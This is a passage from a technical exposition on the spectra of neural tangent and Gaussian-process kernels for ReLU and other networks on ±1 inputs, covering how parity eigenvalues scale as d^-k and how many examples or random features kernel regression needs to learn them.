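The d^-k law for the ReLU NTK follows from Yang and Salman's theorem, but *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) attributes it to *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020). Daniely and Malach's paper proves a limit on what any fixed set of features can do, but it does not compute the NTK's eigenvalues.

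### A fixed total, divided among more and more parities

The d^-k law can look like a strong distaste for interactions built into the kernel. Most of it comes from division. Set y = x in the expansion of the kernel into eigenfunctions. Every parity squares to 1, so

Φ(1) = Σ_k C(d, k) · μ_k,

where C(d, k) is the number of parities of order k. The kernel has a fixed total of Φ(1) to distribute over all 2^d parities. The part that goes to order k, C(d, k)·μ_k, hardly changes with d. Since C(d, k) is close to d^k/k! for large d, it tends to a_k. For the ReLU kernel with 30 switches:

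| Order k | Parities of that order | Eigenvalue μ_k | Share of the total | Limit a_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.324 | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 0.0167 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 435 | 3.6 × 10^-4 | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 4.6 × 10^-7 | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| 6 | 593,775 | 6.2 × 10^-9 | 0.37% | 0.40% |

(Order 3 gets nothing because this Φ has no odd power above the first; *Beyond ReLU* (2025) ties the nonzero eigenvalues on the sphere to the nonzero coefficients in the same way.)

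If the number of switches doubles from 30 to 60, the share of order 4 barely changes, from 1.26 to 1.29 per cent, but it is now divided among 487,635 parities, so μ₄ falls by a factor of 17. The label doesn't depend on the thirty added switches, but they make it harder to learn because the kernel has the same eigenvalue for every set of four switches, so the new sets take up most of the share.

The same calculation explains the gap between the panel and the sphere. In 30 dimensions the sphere has 40,455 independent harmonics of degree 4, because terms such as x₁²x₂x₃ are not redundant there as they are on the panel. Their total share is 1.25 per cent, almost the same as on the panel, but it is divided among more functions, so each gets less.

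Because no eigenvalue of a dot-product kernel is negative, the identity also implies that μ_k is at most Φ(1)/C(d, k). With Φ(1) = 1, this bound is 3.6 × 10^-5 for order 4 and 30 switches, about 79 times the ReLU kernel's eigenvalue. Only a kernel that puts its entire total on order 4 reaches the bound. The average of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) over all 27,405 sets of four switches is such a kernel, but it can represent only sums of four-way parities.

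The squared overlap of each hidden unit is also divided among many parities. The NNGP kernel is an average over random hidden units, so μ_k is the average squared overlap between the parity and one random unit, times the factor 2 in the kernel's definition. Daniely and Malach make this kind of argument about a hidden unit's gate, the factor that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The gate never exceeds 1 in size, so by Parseval's theorem its squared overlaps with all the parities add up to at most 1. Averaged over the sets of k switches that leave out one given switch, the squared overlap is at most 1/C(d − 1, k). With 30 switches and k = 4 there are 23,751 such sets, so a typical overlap is at most about 0.0065, and a random unit is no more likely to overlap strongly with the parity of the four switches that matter than with the parity of any other four.

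### What the activation contributes

The coefficient a_k depends on the activation σ, not on d. If σ has coefficients b₀, b₁, b₂, … in the Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, then E[σ(u)σ(v)] = Σ b_k²·t^k for two standard Gaussians u and v with correlation t. With one hidden layer and the normalisation used here, a_k is therefore 2b_k². In *Characterizing the spectrum of the NTK via a power series expansion*, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022) extend this to the NTK of networks of any depth with a layer-by-layer recursion, and observe that the NTK's a_k decay quickly when the activation's Hermite coefficients do.

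The two effects multiply, so μ_k ≈ a_k / C(d, k). On the panel this gives 0.0133/27,405 = 4.8 × 10^-7, which happens to be closer to the true value than k!·a_k·d^-k is. Dividing by 27,405 shrinks the eigenvalue far more than the activation does, since the activation accounts for only a factor of 75.

Switching from the NNGP kernel to the NTK changes only the coefficients. For one hidden layer without bias, the recursion of Murray and colleagues multiplies each a_k by k + 1, so a₄ becomes 5/(24π). The full series gives μ₄ ≈ 2.5 × 10^-6, about five times the NNGP value. Part of this increase comes from the NTK's larger total, Φ(1) = 2. As d grows, both eigenvalues still fall as d^-4.

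### The eigenvalue as a prior

An eigenvalue also has a meaning before any training. Yang and Salman write a draw from the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide random network as

f = Σ_S √μ_|S| · g_S · χ_S,

where |S| is the size of S and the g_S are independent standard Gaussians. So the eigenvalue μ_k is the variance, over random networks, of the coefficient on any one parity of order k.

For the ReLU network on the panel, the output at any setting has variance Φ(1) = 1. On average, half of that variance comes from single switches, about a third from the constant, and 1.26 per cent from all the four-way parities together. The coefficient on the parity of switches 3, 8, 17 and 26 has a standard deviation of √(4.6 × 10^-7), or about 0.0007. To match the label, this coefficient must be 1, which is about 1,470 standard deviations from zero. For a label that copies a single switch, the required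 coefficient is only 7.7 standard deviations from zero. The squares of these distances are 1/μ₄ and 1/μ₁, the squared kernel norms of the two functions. A random network is therefore very unlikely to resemble a function with a large norm.

Networks of modest width are also biased toward simple functions. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random ReLU networks with seven ±1 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and rounded the outputs so that each network computed a yes-or-no function. One of the 2^128 possible functions came up more than 10 per cent of the time. In the corresponding infinite-width kernel, with weight and bias variances of 2, the constant function accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variance.

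When gradient descent trains only the last layer of a very wide network to convergence, the result corresponds to Bayesian inference with this Gaussian process as the prior, conditioned on the training labels. For the panel's label, the training examples have to overcome a prior that assigns a variance of 4.6 × 10^-7 to the right parity and to each of 27,404 wrong ones.

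## How activation, bias and depth change the decay

The one-layer ReLU kernel could not learn the panel's label at all if the label were the product of three switches instead of four. The kernel's eigenvalue μ₃ is exactly zero, so the Gaussian-process prior gives every three-way parity zero variance, and no amount of data can change a coefficient with zero prior variance.

### Why one ReLU layer misses the odd orders

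ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value: max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. A network with one hidden layer, no bias and output weights c_j therefore computes

f(x) = ½ Σ_j c_j (w_j·x)/√d + ½ Σ_j c_j |w_j·x|/√d.

The first sum is linear in the switches, and different parities are uncorrelated, so its overlap with the product x₁x₂x₃ is zero. The second sum keeps its value when all 30 switches flip, because flipping them only changes the sign inside the absolute value. The product changes sign under the same flip, so the contributions from each setting and its opposite cancel, and this overlap is also zero. The same holds for every parity of odd order above one.

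This argument does not depend on the hidden weights being random, so a network of this form has no overlap with x₁x₂x₃ at any width, however it is trained. Its test error is therefore 1 + E[f²], which is never better than predicting zero. If the even part of f matches the label at one input, it has the wrong sign at the opposite input.

This is consistent with the power series. The NNGP kernel's Φ has no odd powers above the first, and the NTK only multiplies the kth coefficient by k + 1, so those coefficients remain zero.

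Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, proved the corresponding result on the sphere and tested it on a circle. They trained the output weights of a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units on 51 points from the curve cos(3θ). The network fitted every point using only even frequencies, but its predictions between the points were poor. The same network fitted cos(4θ) well. For this kind of network, *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) gives the learnable orders as 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

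### How a bias or a second layer restores them

A bias, a constant added to a unit's weighted sum, helps only if it is in the hidden units. A bias at the output just adds a constant to the kernel. In a table by Murray and colleagues for a ReLU network with an output bias and no other, orders 3 and 5 still contribute nothing to the NTK.

The size of the hidden bias also matters. One way to include a bias is to add a 31st switch that is always up. A three-way parity of the real switches then equals the four-way parity that includes the extra switch, because the extra switch only multiplies it by +1. Its eigenvalue is therefore the sum of μ₃ and μ₄ for a 31-switch kernel, which is 0 + 4.0 × 10^-7. The kernel can now learn x₁x₂x₃, but the eigenvalue falls as d^-4 instead of d^-3.

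To get d^-3 decay, the bias has to be as large as the whole weighted sum. If the two have equal variance, the NNGP kernel becomes Φ((1 + t)/2), up to a constant factor. Multiplying out a term such as (1 + t)⁴ produces 4t³, so the cubic coefficient is no longer zero but about 0.005. With 30 switches, μ₃ is about 1.2 × 10^-6. But the bias also reduces the share of the kernel's total that goes to order 4, from 1.33 to 0.26 per cent in the limit of large d.

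Ju, Lin and Shroff (2022), in *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model*, call a small bias "normal bias" and a large one "balanced bias". They found that normal bias hurts the NTK of a network with one hidden layer when d is large, and that balanced bias avoids the problem. With two hidden layers, the choice of bias had no obvious effect.

For the NTK, the bias can start at zero if it is trained. The gradient of a unit's output with respect to its bias is proportional to the unit's 0-or-1 gate, which contributes (π − arccos t)/π to the kernel. The power series of this function contains every odd power of t. The NNGP kernel describes training only the last layer, so the biases keep their initial values and must be random to have the same effect. Yang and Li (2026) get this effect without a bias in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized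 Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*. They add the gates at initialisation to the network as extra features, and every eigenvalue of the resulting NTK is positive.

A ReLU network with a second hidden layer needs no bias. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive and offsets the input to the next layer. In the kernel, Φ(Φ(t)), the constant 1/π in the inner Φ acts as this bias. The limit of d³·μ₃ is then about 0.175, and order 3 accounts for 2.9 per cent of the total. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) left the bias out of its deeper networks because experiments indicated that they could represent all functions without it. Ju and colleagues then proved that a network with two hidden layers can learn every polynomial of finite degree by training only the middle weights.

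The ReLU NTK therefore has eigenvalues of order d^-k for every k only if the network has two hidden layers, or one hidden layer with a bias that scales with the input. Ganguli and Constantinescu use a kernel with a bias term for this reason. The four-switch label needs neither condition, because four is even.

### Training the last layer or every layer

The NTK also divides its total among the orders differently from the NNGP kernel. For one hidden ReLU layer without bias, the NTK has k + 1 times the NNGP coefficient at order k and twice the total, so its share at that order is (k + 1)/2 times as large. The constant's share halves, the share of single switches stays at 50 per cent, and the share of order 4 rises by a factor of 2.5, from 1.33 to 3.3 per cent. The power of d stays the same.

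Yang and Salman computed such shares, which they call fractional variance, for 128 inputs and many combinations of depth, bias and activation. The NNGP kernel usually had the larger share at orders 0 and 1, and the NTK at higher orders. They expected training all layers to be better for learning interactions and training only the last layer to be better for learning the simplest functions.

To test this, they trained networks of width 1,000, with one to five hidden layers, on random combinations of ten parities of the same order, from 0 to 6. Each run took 100,000 steps with 1,000 fresh examples per step, and they recorded its lowest validation loss. Training only the last layer was meaningfully better than training all layers only when the target was a constant. The shares do not fully account for this result. For erf networks (the error function, an S-shaped activation), the NTK's share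 was sometimes smaller than the NNGP kernel's at order 1 and above, yet training all layers was never worse at those orders. The networks were also finite and trained for many steps, so their hidden layers may have adapted to the target in ways that the NTK leaves out.

### Depth helps up to a point

Adding hidden layers has two opposite effects on the order-4 share. Each layer applies Φ to the previous kernel, which creates higher powers of t. But a random ReLU layer also makes the signals from any two settings more alike, and this moves weight to the constant. For the bias-free NNGP kernel, composing Φ with itself gives the following shares of the total in the limit of large d:

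| Hidden layers | Constant | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0 | 1.33% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 13.8% | 2.92% | 1.59% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% | 3.57% | 1.91% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 3.44% | 1.97% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 3.09% | 1.87% |

The share of order 2 is largest with one hidden layer, the share of order 3 with three layers, and the share of order 4 with four. For order 4, the share with four layers is only about one and a half times the share with one.

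Yang and Salman found the same pattern for both kernels on 128 inputs. The best depth rises with the order of the target, and going deeper than that lowers the share. The effect was much stronger for erf than for ReLU. They also trained bias-free ReLU networks with zero to ten hidden layers on targets of order 0 to 3, and the depth with the lowest loss rose with the order. Some of the rise at order 3 must come from the missing odd orders, because a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent an order-3 target at any width. The trend was the same for inputs on the sphere and for Gaussian inputs. They left out the results for orders above 3 because the losses were high at every depth.

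They also looked for a best depth on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The best networks had one hidden layer when only the last layer was trained, and about five when all layers were. Nobody knows the interaction order of these labels, so the results support the existence of a best depth but don't show that it depends on interaction order.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that as a ReLU network with biases gets deeper, its normalised NTK matrix approaches a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all equal. In that limit, every new input is equally similar to every training input, so kernel regression makes the same prediction for every new input.

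### Eigenvalues never rise along the even or the odd orders

Depth, bias and activation can move weight between orders, but there is a limit to how far. Yang and Salman proved that for the NNGP kernel or NTK of any fully connected network on the switch panel,

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ ….

The reason is short. Let S be a set of k switches that includes i and j, and let S′ be the same set without these two. Subtracting the formulas for the two eigenvalues gives

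μ_{k−2} − μ_k = E[χ_{S′}(z) · (1 − z_i z_j) · Φ((z₁ + … + z_d)/d)].

The factor 1 − z_i z_j is 0 when z_i and z_j are equal and 2 when they differ. They differ half the time, and then they add to zero and drop out of the sum inside Φ. What remains is

E[χ_{S′}(z) · Φ((sum of the other d − 2 entries)/d)].

This difference is the eigenvalue of a parity of k − 2 switches on a panel with two fewer switches, for a kernel whose power series still has no negative coefficients. Such an eigenvalue is a sum of nonnegative terms, so the difference cannot be negative.

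On the 30-switch panel, for example, the parity of all 30 switches has the smallest eigenvalue of any even order. The theorem does not compare even orders with odd ones. Eigenvalues can increase from an odd order to the next even one, as in the one-layer ReLU kernel, where μ₃ = 0 and μ₄ = 4.6 × 10^-7.

The theorem also allows eigenvalues to tie, and in a deep erf network nearly all of them do. The error function is odd (erf(−z) = −erf(z)), so without biases, flipping all the inputs flips the sign of the network's output. All even orders therefore have eigenvalue zero. Yang and Salman computed the NNGP eigenvalues for seven ±1 inputs, 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, and found that all the odd orders had equal eigenvalues. They describe the random network as "white noise" on the odd functions. Rounding its output to ±1 gives every odd yes-or-no function the same probability, so the preference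 for simple functions disappears.

Giving parities equal eigenvalues does not make interactions easy to learn. Seven inputs have 64 parities of odd order. If these all have the same eigenvalue, the kernel is proportional to the sum of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) over the 64 sets, which is 64 when x = y, −64 when y is the exact opposite of x and 0 otherwise. Kernel regression then predicts zero at any setting of the inputs unless the training set contains that setting or its opposite. The three-way parity is no harder to learn than a single input only because the kernel has to memorise both.

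### Two meanings of "eigenvalue decay"

So far the order k has been fixed while the number of inputs d grows, and the eigenvalue falls as d^-k. Much of the kernel literature instead uses "decay" to mean how eigenvalues fall when d is fixed and the degree ℓ of the eigenfunction grows. This second limit does not exist on the Boolean hypercube, where the order cannot exceed d, so these results are for the sphere.

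In the simplest case, the circle (d = 2), the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and Ganguli and Constantinescu explain the decay through the shape of the kernel. As a function of the angle θ between two inputs, the ReLU NTK has a kink at θ = 0, like |θ|. The Fourier coefficients of a function with such a kink fall as the inverse square of the frequency ℓ, so the eigenvalues fall as ℓ^-2. More layers do not remove the kink, and for a network of depth D the eigenvalues lie between two constant multiples of D²/ℓ².

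In d dimensions, the NTK's eigenvalues fall as ℓ^-d and the NNGP kernel's as ℓ^-(d+2). *Beyond ReLU*, building on earlier proofs, states that a ReLU network has the same exponent at every depth, provided it has a bias (a random one for the NNGP kernel) or at least two hidden layers. A function with a finite norm under either kernel at one depth therefore has a finite norm under that kernel at every other depth, and the two norms differ by at most a constant factor.

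Yang and Salman's results on depth are compatible with this, because the shares in the table above change only the constants, which are what matter for a parity of four switches. In 30 dimensions, the power law is also a very poor approximation at low degree. Between degrees 4 and 6, the eigenvalue of the one-layer NNGP kernel on the sphere falls by a factor of about 140, whereas the power law ℓ^-32 would give a factor of about 430,000.

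Yang and Salman argue that the more realistic limit keeps the order fixed while the input dimension d grows. With 128 inputs there are 275,584,033 parities of order up to 5, far more than the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet. A dataset the size of ImageNet cannot even detect the eigenvalues of higher-order parities.

### Activations other than ReLU

With fixed k and growing d, the activation matters only through the coefficient a_k, which sets the constant in front of d^-k and can make it zero. With fixed d and growing degree ℓ, the activation also changes how fast the eigenvalues decay. *Beyond ReLU* shows that this rate depends on how smooth the activation is at zero. If the s-th derivative is the first to jump there, the NTK's eigenvalues fall as ℓ^-(d+2s−2) and the NNGP kernel's as ℓ^-(d+2s). ReLU has s = 1, as do LeakyReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, and SELU,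 which follows an exponential curve there.

| Activation | NTK decay with degree, with a bias | Orders missing without a bias, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, LeakyReLU | ℓ^-d | odd orders from 3 |
| SELU | ℓ^-d | none |
| CELU (an exponential curve with no jump in slope) | ℓ^-(d+2) | none |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | faster than any power | odd orders from 3 |
| tanh | faster than any power | all even orders |

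GELU and ReLU lose the odd orders above the first because each is z/2 plus an even function. SELU keeps them because its curved half means it can't be written as a straight line plus an even function.

Without a bias, adding layers to a tanh network does not help. Tanh is an odd function, so the network's output changes sign when all the switches flip, while the four-switch label keeps its value. The label's eigenvalue is therefore zero at every depth. In the table by Murray and colleagues, for one hidden layer with a bias only at the output, order 3 contributes 6.0 per cent of the NTK's total for tanh and nothing for ReLU, while order 4 contributes nothing for tanh and 2.2 per cent for ReLU.

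For polynomial activations, depth sets the highest degree that the kernel can represent. *Beyond ReLU* shows that with an activation of degree m and H hidden layers, the kernel's eigenvalues are zero for all degrees above m^H. A network with the activation z² and one hidden layer therefore cannot learn the four-switch label from any number of examples, but with two hidden layers its kernel can represent degree 4.

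## How many examples and random features are needed

Kernel regression with the one-layer ReLU kernel needs about 30,000 labeled settings of the 30-switch panel to recover half of the four-switch label, and about 160,000 to recover nine tenths. Both numbers come from the eigenvalues in the last two sections and a further equation, which is approximate but starts from an exact statement about how much any kernel can learn from n examples.

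### Each example adds one unit of learnability

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines the learnability of a function f with E[f²] = 1, such as a parity, as the overlap E[f(x) f̂(x)], where f̂ is the function that kernel regression fits to training inputs labeled with f. For a parity, this is its coefficient in f̂. The learnability of an eigenfunction always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 without data and never falls when an example is added.

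Kernel regression obeys a conservation law. With no ridge, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n, the number of training examples, and with a positive ridge they add up to less than n. The law holds for every kernel and every training set for which the kernel matrix G is invertible.

The fitted function f̂ depends linearly on f, and only through the n values of f at the training inputs. If we label those inputs with f̂ and fit again, we get f̂ back. So the map from f to f̂ is a projection onto the n-dimensional space of functions c₁K(X₁, x) + … + c_nK(X_n, x). The sum of the learnabilities is the trace of this projection, which equals the dimension of that space, n. A ridge δ shrinks the fit, and the trace becomes the sum of g/(g + δ) over the n eigenvalues g of G, which is less than n.

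The two-switch kernel (x·y)² = 2 + 2·(x₁x₂)(y₁y₂) illustrates the law for a single example X. The fit is f̂(x) = f(X)·K(x, X)/4. If the label is the constant 1, then f̂ = ½ + ½·(X₁X₂)(x₁x₂), so the constant has learnability ½. By the same calculation, x₁x₂ has learnability ½ and the single switches have 0, so the total is 1.

For the panel, the law gives a limit that involves no approximation. Renumbering the switches changes neither a dot-product kernel nor the uniform distribution, so all 27,405 four-way parities have the same learnability on average over training sets. Their learnabilities sum to at most n, so each averages at most n/27,405. With 10,000 examples, no dot-product kernel recovers more than 36 per cent of the label on average, whatever its ridge, and recovering half takes at least 13,703 examples. If the fitted function has coefficient L on the label, the error f − f̂ has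 coefficient 1 − L on the label, so the test error is at least (1 − L)². With 10,000 examples, the test error is therefore at least 0.40 on average.

This counting argument gives no useful bound for the parity of all d inputs, because there is only one such parity. Simon and colleagues instead use Yang and Salman's ordering of the eigenvalues. It implies that this parity has the smallest learnability among the 2^(d−1) parities of even order (or odd order, if d is odd), so its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). With 30 switches, recovering half of this parity takes at least about 268 million examples. This bound is less secure than the one for four switches, because the step from smaller eigenvalue to smaller learnability relies on the approximate formula below.

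### The effective ridge

The conservation law fixes the total but not how the kernel divides it. Simon and colleagues estimate the division with the formula

average learnability of eigenfunction i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ),

where the effective ridge κ is the one positive number that solves

n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ.

The formula matches the approximation λ/(λ + δ/n) from the first section, with κ in place of δ/n. As n grows, κ falls, and the kernel learns an eigenfunction well once κ is far below its eigenvalue.

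The derivation rests on one approximation. The fit depends on the values of all the eigenfunctions at the training inputs, and Simon and colleagues replace these values with independent Gaussian numbers. A standard matrix identity then separates out one eigenfunction and gives its learnability as λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), where κ_i depends only on the training inputs and the other eigenfunctions. With many examples κ_i hardly fluctuates. With many eigenfunctions, exchanging one for another hardly changes it, so a single κ serves for all. The conservation law then determines κ, because without a ridge the learnabilities must add up to n. (For the two-switch kernel and one example, the equation gives κ = 2 and the correct learnabilities of ½.)

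The same approximation gives the test error. For a target f = Σ v_i f_i without label noise, it is

E₀ · Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i², with E₀ = n / (n − Σ_i L_i²),

where L_i is the learnability of eigenfunction i. The sum measures how much of the target the fit leaves out on average. The factor E₀, which is greater than 1, accounts for the random coefficients that the fit puts on wrong functions.

Simon and colleagues tested both formulas on ±1 inputs, on spheres, on a circle cut into discrete points and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the NTK of a ReLU network with four hidden layers as the kernel, and also trained finite networks of width 500. The ±1 experiments used parities of 8 inputs as targets and 30 random training sets. Measured learnabilities and errors lay close to the predicted curves. Simon and colleagues report "good agreement" but give no numerical measure of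 the fit. On the same parities, the predictions remained informative for networks as narrow as 50 units per layer.

Eight inputs have only 256 settings, so these experiments test how the kernel divides its learnability but give little evidence about what happens as d grows. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that the Gaussian replacement does not quite hold for some noisy, low-dimensional data. *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang, 2024) proves that, for polynomial kernels and a large class of input distributions that includes independent ±1 inputs, the error is at most about as large as the Gaussian calculation gives. This bound holds for finite n and d, but it does not show that the error is actually that large.

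### The panel's label

Solving the κ equation with the one-layer ReLU kernel's eigenvalues on the panel and no ridge gives the following learnabilities:

| Examples n | One switch | A pair | Four switches | Six switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 15% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 91% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 6% |
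| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 54% |

With 30,000 examples, there are 30,000 units of learnability. The constant, the single switches and the pairs take about 465 of them, or nearly one each. The four-way parities take about 13,800, of which only half a unit goes to the parity of switches 3, 8, 17 and 26. The remaining 15,800 or so go to parities of six or more switches, each of which gets very little.

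The predicted test error on the label is 0.76 with 10,000 examples, 0.33 with 30,000 and 0.035 with 100,000. At 30,000 examples, 0.25 of the error comes from the missing half of the label. The other 0.08 comes from wrong parities. Each of the 27,404 wrong four-way parities gets a random coefficient with a standard deviation of about 0.0017, which is tiny next to the correct parity's 0.5, but there are many of them. (With 1,000 examples the formula gives an error above 1, worse than predicting zero, which the next section explains.)

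A learner that tries every set of four switches needs about 30 examples to find the right one. A wrong set matches n random labels with probability 2^-n, so after 30 examples, the chance that any of the 27,404 wrong sets still fits is about 1 in 40,000. The kernel needs about a thousand times as many examples to recover half of the label, because it divides its learnability evenly among all the sets.

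### Why the number grows as d^k

The κ equation gives a simple estimate for any order. A parity of order k is half learned when κ equals its eigenvalue μ_k. Write s_k for the part of the kernel's total that goes to order k, so that μ_k = s_k/C(d, k), and put κ = μ_k in the equation. With no ridge:

- The lower-order parities are nearly fully learned and contribute about one unit each.
- The C(d, k) parities of order k contribute half a unit each.
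- The higher-order parities have eigenvalues far below κ, so each contributes about its eigenvalue divided by κ. Together they contribute R·C(d, k), where R is the kernel's total above order k divided by s_k.

This gives

n ≈ (number of lower-order parities) + C(d, k)·(½ + R).

On the panel, order 4 accounts for 0.0126 of the kernel's total and the orders above it for 0.0072, so R is 0.57 and the estimate is 465 + 27,405 × 1.07, or about 29,900 examples. The full equation gives 29,800. As d grows with k fixed, R tends to a constant (0.70 for this kernel at order 4), the number of lower-order parities becomes negligible, and C(d, k) grows as d^k, so the number of examples also grows as d^k. For a panel of 60 switches, the same calculation gives about 560,000 examples, 19 times as many for the same four relevant switches.

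The rule "about d^k examples" gives only the growth rate. For the panel, d^k is 810,000, which is 27 times the actual requirement. With that many examples, the kernel would recover 98.5 per cent of the label. Most of the gap is the factor k!, which is 24 here, because d^k counts ordered lists of k switches and the kernel only has to distinguish unordered sets. The rest of the difference between d^k and C(d, k) (27,405) comes from lists with repeated switches. C(d, k) is a better estimate, up to a constant that depends on how much of the kernel's total goes to higher orders. A kernel that gives order k a small share compared with the orders above it has a large R and needs more examples.

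Results on the sphere give the same threshold. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) derives exact limiting formulas for the error when n and d grow together, with n proportional to d^r for a whole number r. The learning curve can peak whenever n is near d^r/r!, which is roughly the number of independent harmonics of degree r. The formulas assume that the target's coefficients at degree r and above are random. The paper does not prove them for a fixed target, but its simulations support that case.

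### The error falls one order at a time

By the κ equation, the ReLU kernel needs about 26 examples to recover half of a single switch, about 300 for half of a pair, 30,000 for half of a four-way parity and almost 900,000 for half of a six-way parity. As examples are added, the error on a target with weight at several orders therefore falls in steps, with little change between them.

Mei and colleagues proved this for large d. When n is well between d^s and d^(s+1) for some whole number s, kernel ridge regression recovers the part of the target with degree at most s and predicts zero for the rest, so the test error is close to the target's weight above degree s. The theorem holds for each individual target, not just in the worst case or on average, and it allows label noise.

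The AND of four switches has variance at every order from 1 to 4, so its test error falls in steps as n grows. As a share of that variance, the error is about 1 when n is well below d, 0.73 between d and d², 0.33 between d² and d³, 0.07 between d³ and d⁴, and zero beyond d⁴. For the parity of four switches, the error stays at 1 until n reaches d⁴, then drops to zero in a single step.

The mechanism is visible in the kernel matrix. Split the matrix G into a part from the low-order parities and a part from the high-order ones. On the panel, the part from order four up has 0.0198 in every diagonal entry. Its off-diagonal entries average zero and have a typical size of 0.00008, because two random settings agree on about half of the parities and the contributions cancel. This part is therefore almost 0.0198 times the identity matrix, which is exactly what adding a ridge of 0.0198 would do. Mei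 and colleagues prove that, in general, the eigenfunctions the kernel cannot yet learn act as an extra ridge, equal to the sum of their eigenvalues. Kernel ridge regression then behaves as if it had unlimited data and an effective ridge of

κ ≈ (δ + sum of the unlearned eigenvalues) / n.

For the panel with 10,000 examples and δ = 0, this gives κ ≈ 1.98 × 10^-6 and a learnability of 19 per cent for the four-switch label, compared with 20 per cent from the κ equation. The approximation fails when the many small off-diagonal entries add up to as much as the diagonal. That happens at about 43,000 examples, when n·μ₄ reaches 0.0198. The kernel also starts to learn four-way parities well at roughly that number of examples.

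The theorem assumes that the higher moments of the low-order eigenfunctions are at most a constant times the matching power of their second moment. This rules out functions that are zero almost everywhere and huge at a few inputs. The theorem also assumes that the unlearned part of the kernel has nearly the same value at (x, x) for every input x, and that its eigenvalues don't fall too fast. For uniform ±1 inputs, the moment condition holds at any fixed order, and the condition on (x, x) holds exactly for dot-product kernels because every parity squares to 1.

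For networks on ±1 inputs, the activation must also have a nonzero component at every order up to the threshold, must not be a low-degree polynomial, and must not oscillate very rapidly. Plain ReLU fails the first condition because it has no components at odd orders above one, but the shifted version max(z − c, 0) satisfies it for typical c. So this version of the theorem does not cover the panel's kernel, whose steps at orders 1, 2, 4 and 6 come from the κ equation instead.

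The theorem is also asymptotic. At d = 30 the steps overlap, and with 10,000 examples the kernel has only just finished learning the pairs but has already learned a fifth of each four-way parity. Gavrilopoulos and colleagues point out that in results of this kind, the input distribution, the kernel and the target all change as d grows, so the theorem does not describe one fixed problem with more and more data.

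Replacing least squares with another loss does not avoid the steps. Mei and colleagues show that no choice of coefficients c_i in Σ c_i K(X_i, x), even one made with full knowledge of the target, can bring the error much below the target's weight on the unlearned eigenfunctions. This is because the n functions K(X_i, x) do not span enough of the high-order space, so the limit also applies to support vector machines and every other method that predicts with such a sum.

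### Random features

A random-feature model is also limited by its number of features, N, because even with unlimited data it can express only an N-dimensional space of functions. The argument for a kernel with n examples applies here with N in place of n. The squared lengths of the four-way parities' projections onto this space add up to at most N. Because the hidden weights are independent draws from one Gaussian, all 27,405 projections have the same squared length on average. The best possible fit to the panel's label therefore has an average error of at least 1 − N/27,405, which is 0.64 for 10,000 random features.

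Mei and colleagues proved the general rule for large d, under similar assumptions and with a clear gap between the eigenvalues of the components that the model learns and those of the components it does not. When one of n and N is much larger than the other, the model has the same error as the kernel trained on min(n, N) examples. An order-k parity therefore needs on the order of d^k features as well as d^k examples.

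Adding features beyond a moderate multiple of n barely reduces the error, because the number of examples is then the limit. The extra features do no harm, even when the model has far more weights than examples and fits the training labels exactly. For a given n, the smallest N that works well is somewhat larger than n, for example n^1.1. Setting N equal to n is a poor choice because, without a ridge, the error peaks there.

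They illustrated this with a fourth-degree polynomial on a sphere in 50 dimensions, with 40 per cent of its weight at each of degrees 1 and 2 and 10 per cent at each of degrees 3 and 4. They used the activation max(z − 0.5, 0), with no ridge penalty or label noise, and averaged each error over ten runs. The map of errors looked the same with n and N exchanged. Even with n and N both around 50³ = 125,000, the error did not reach zero, because learning the degree-4 part would require both to be much larger than 50⁴, or about 6 million.

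Far fewer features appear to be needed in an older result by Rudi and Rosasco, who proved that about √n·log n features are enough to match the kernel's error guarantee. Mei and colleagues trace the difference to what each result measures. Rudi and Rosasco fix d and bound the worst error over all functions with kernel norm at most r. Their bound is r²/√n times a constant that can depend on d. For the panel's label, r² is 2.2 million. Ignoring the constant, the bound falls below 1, the error of predicting zero, only after about 5 trillion examples, which is several thousand times the number of settings of the panel. The guarantee is therefore true but uninformative for a target like this at any realistic n.

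### Rotation-invariant kernels learn only low-degree polynomials

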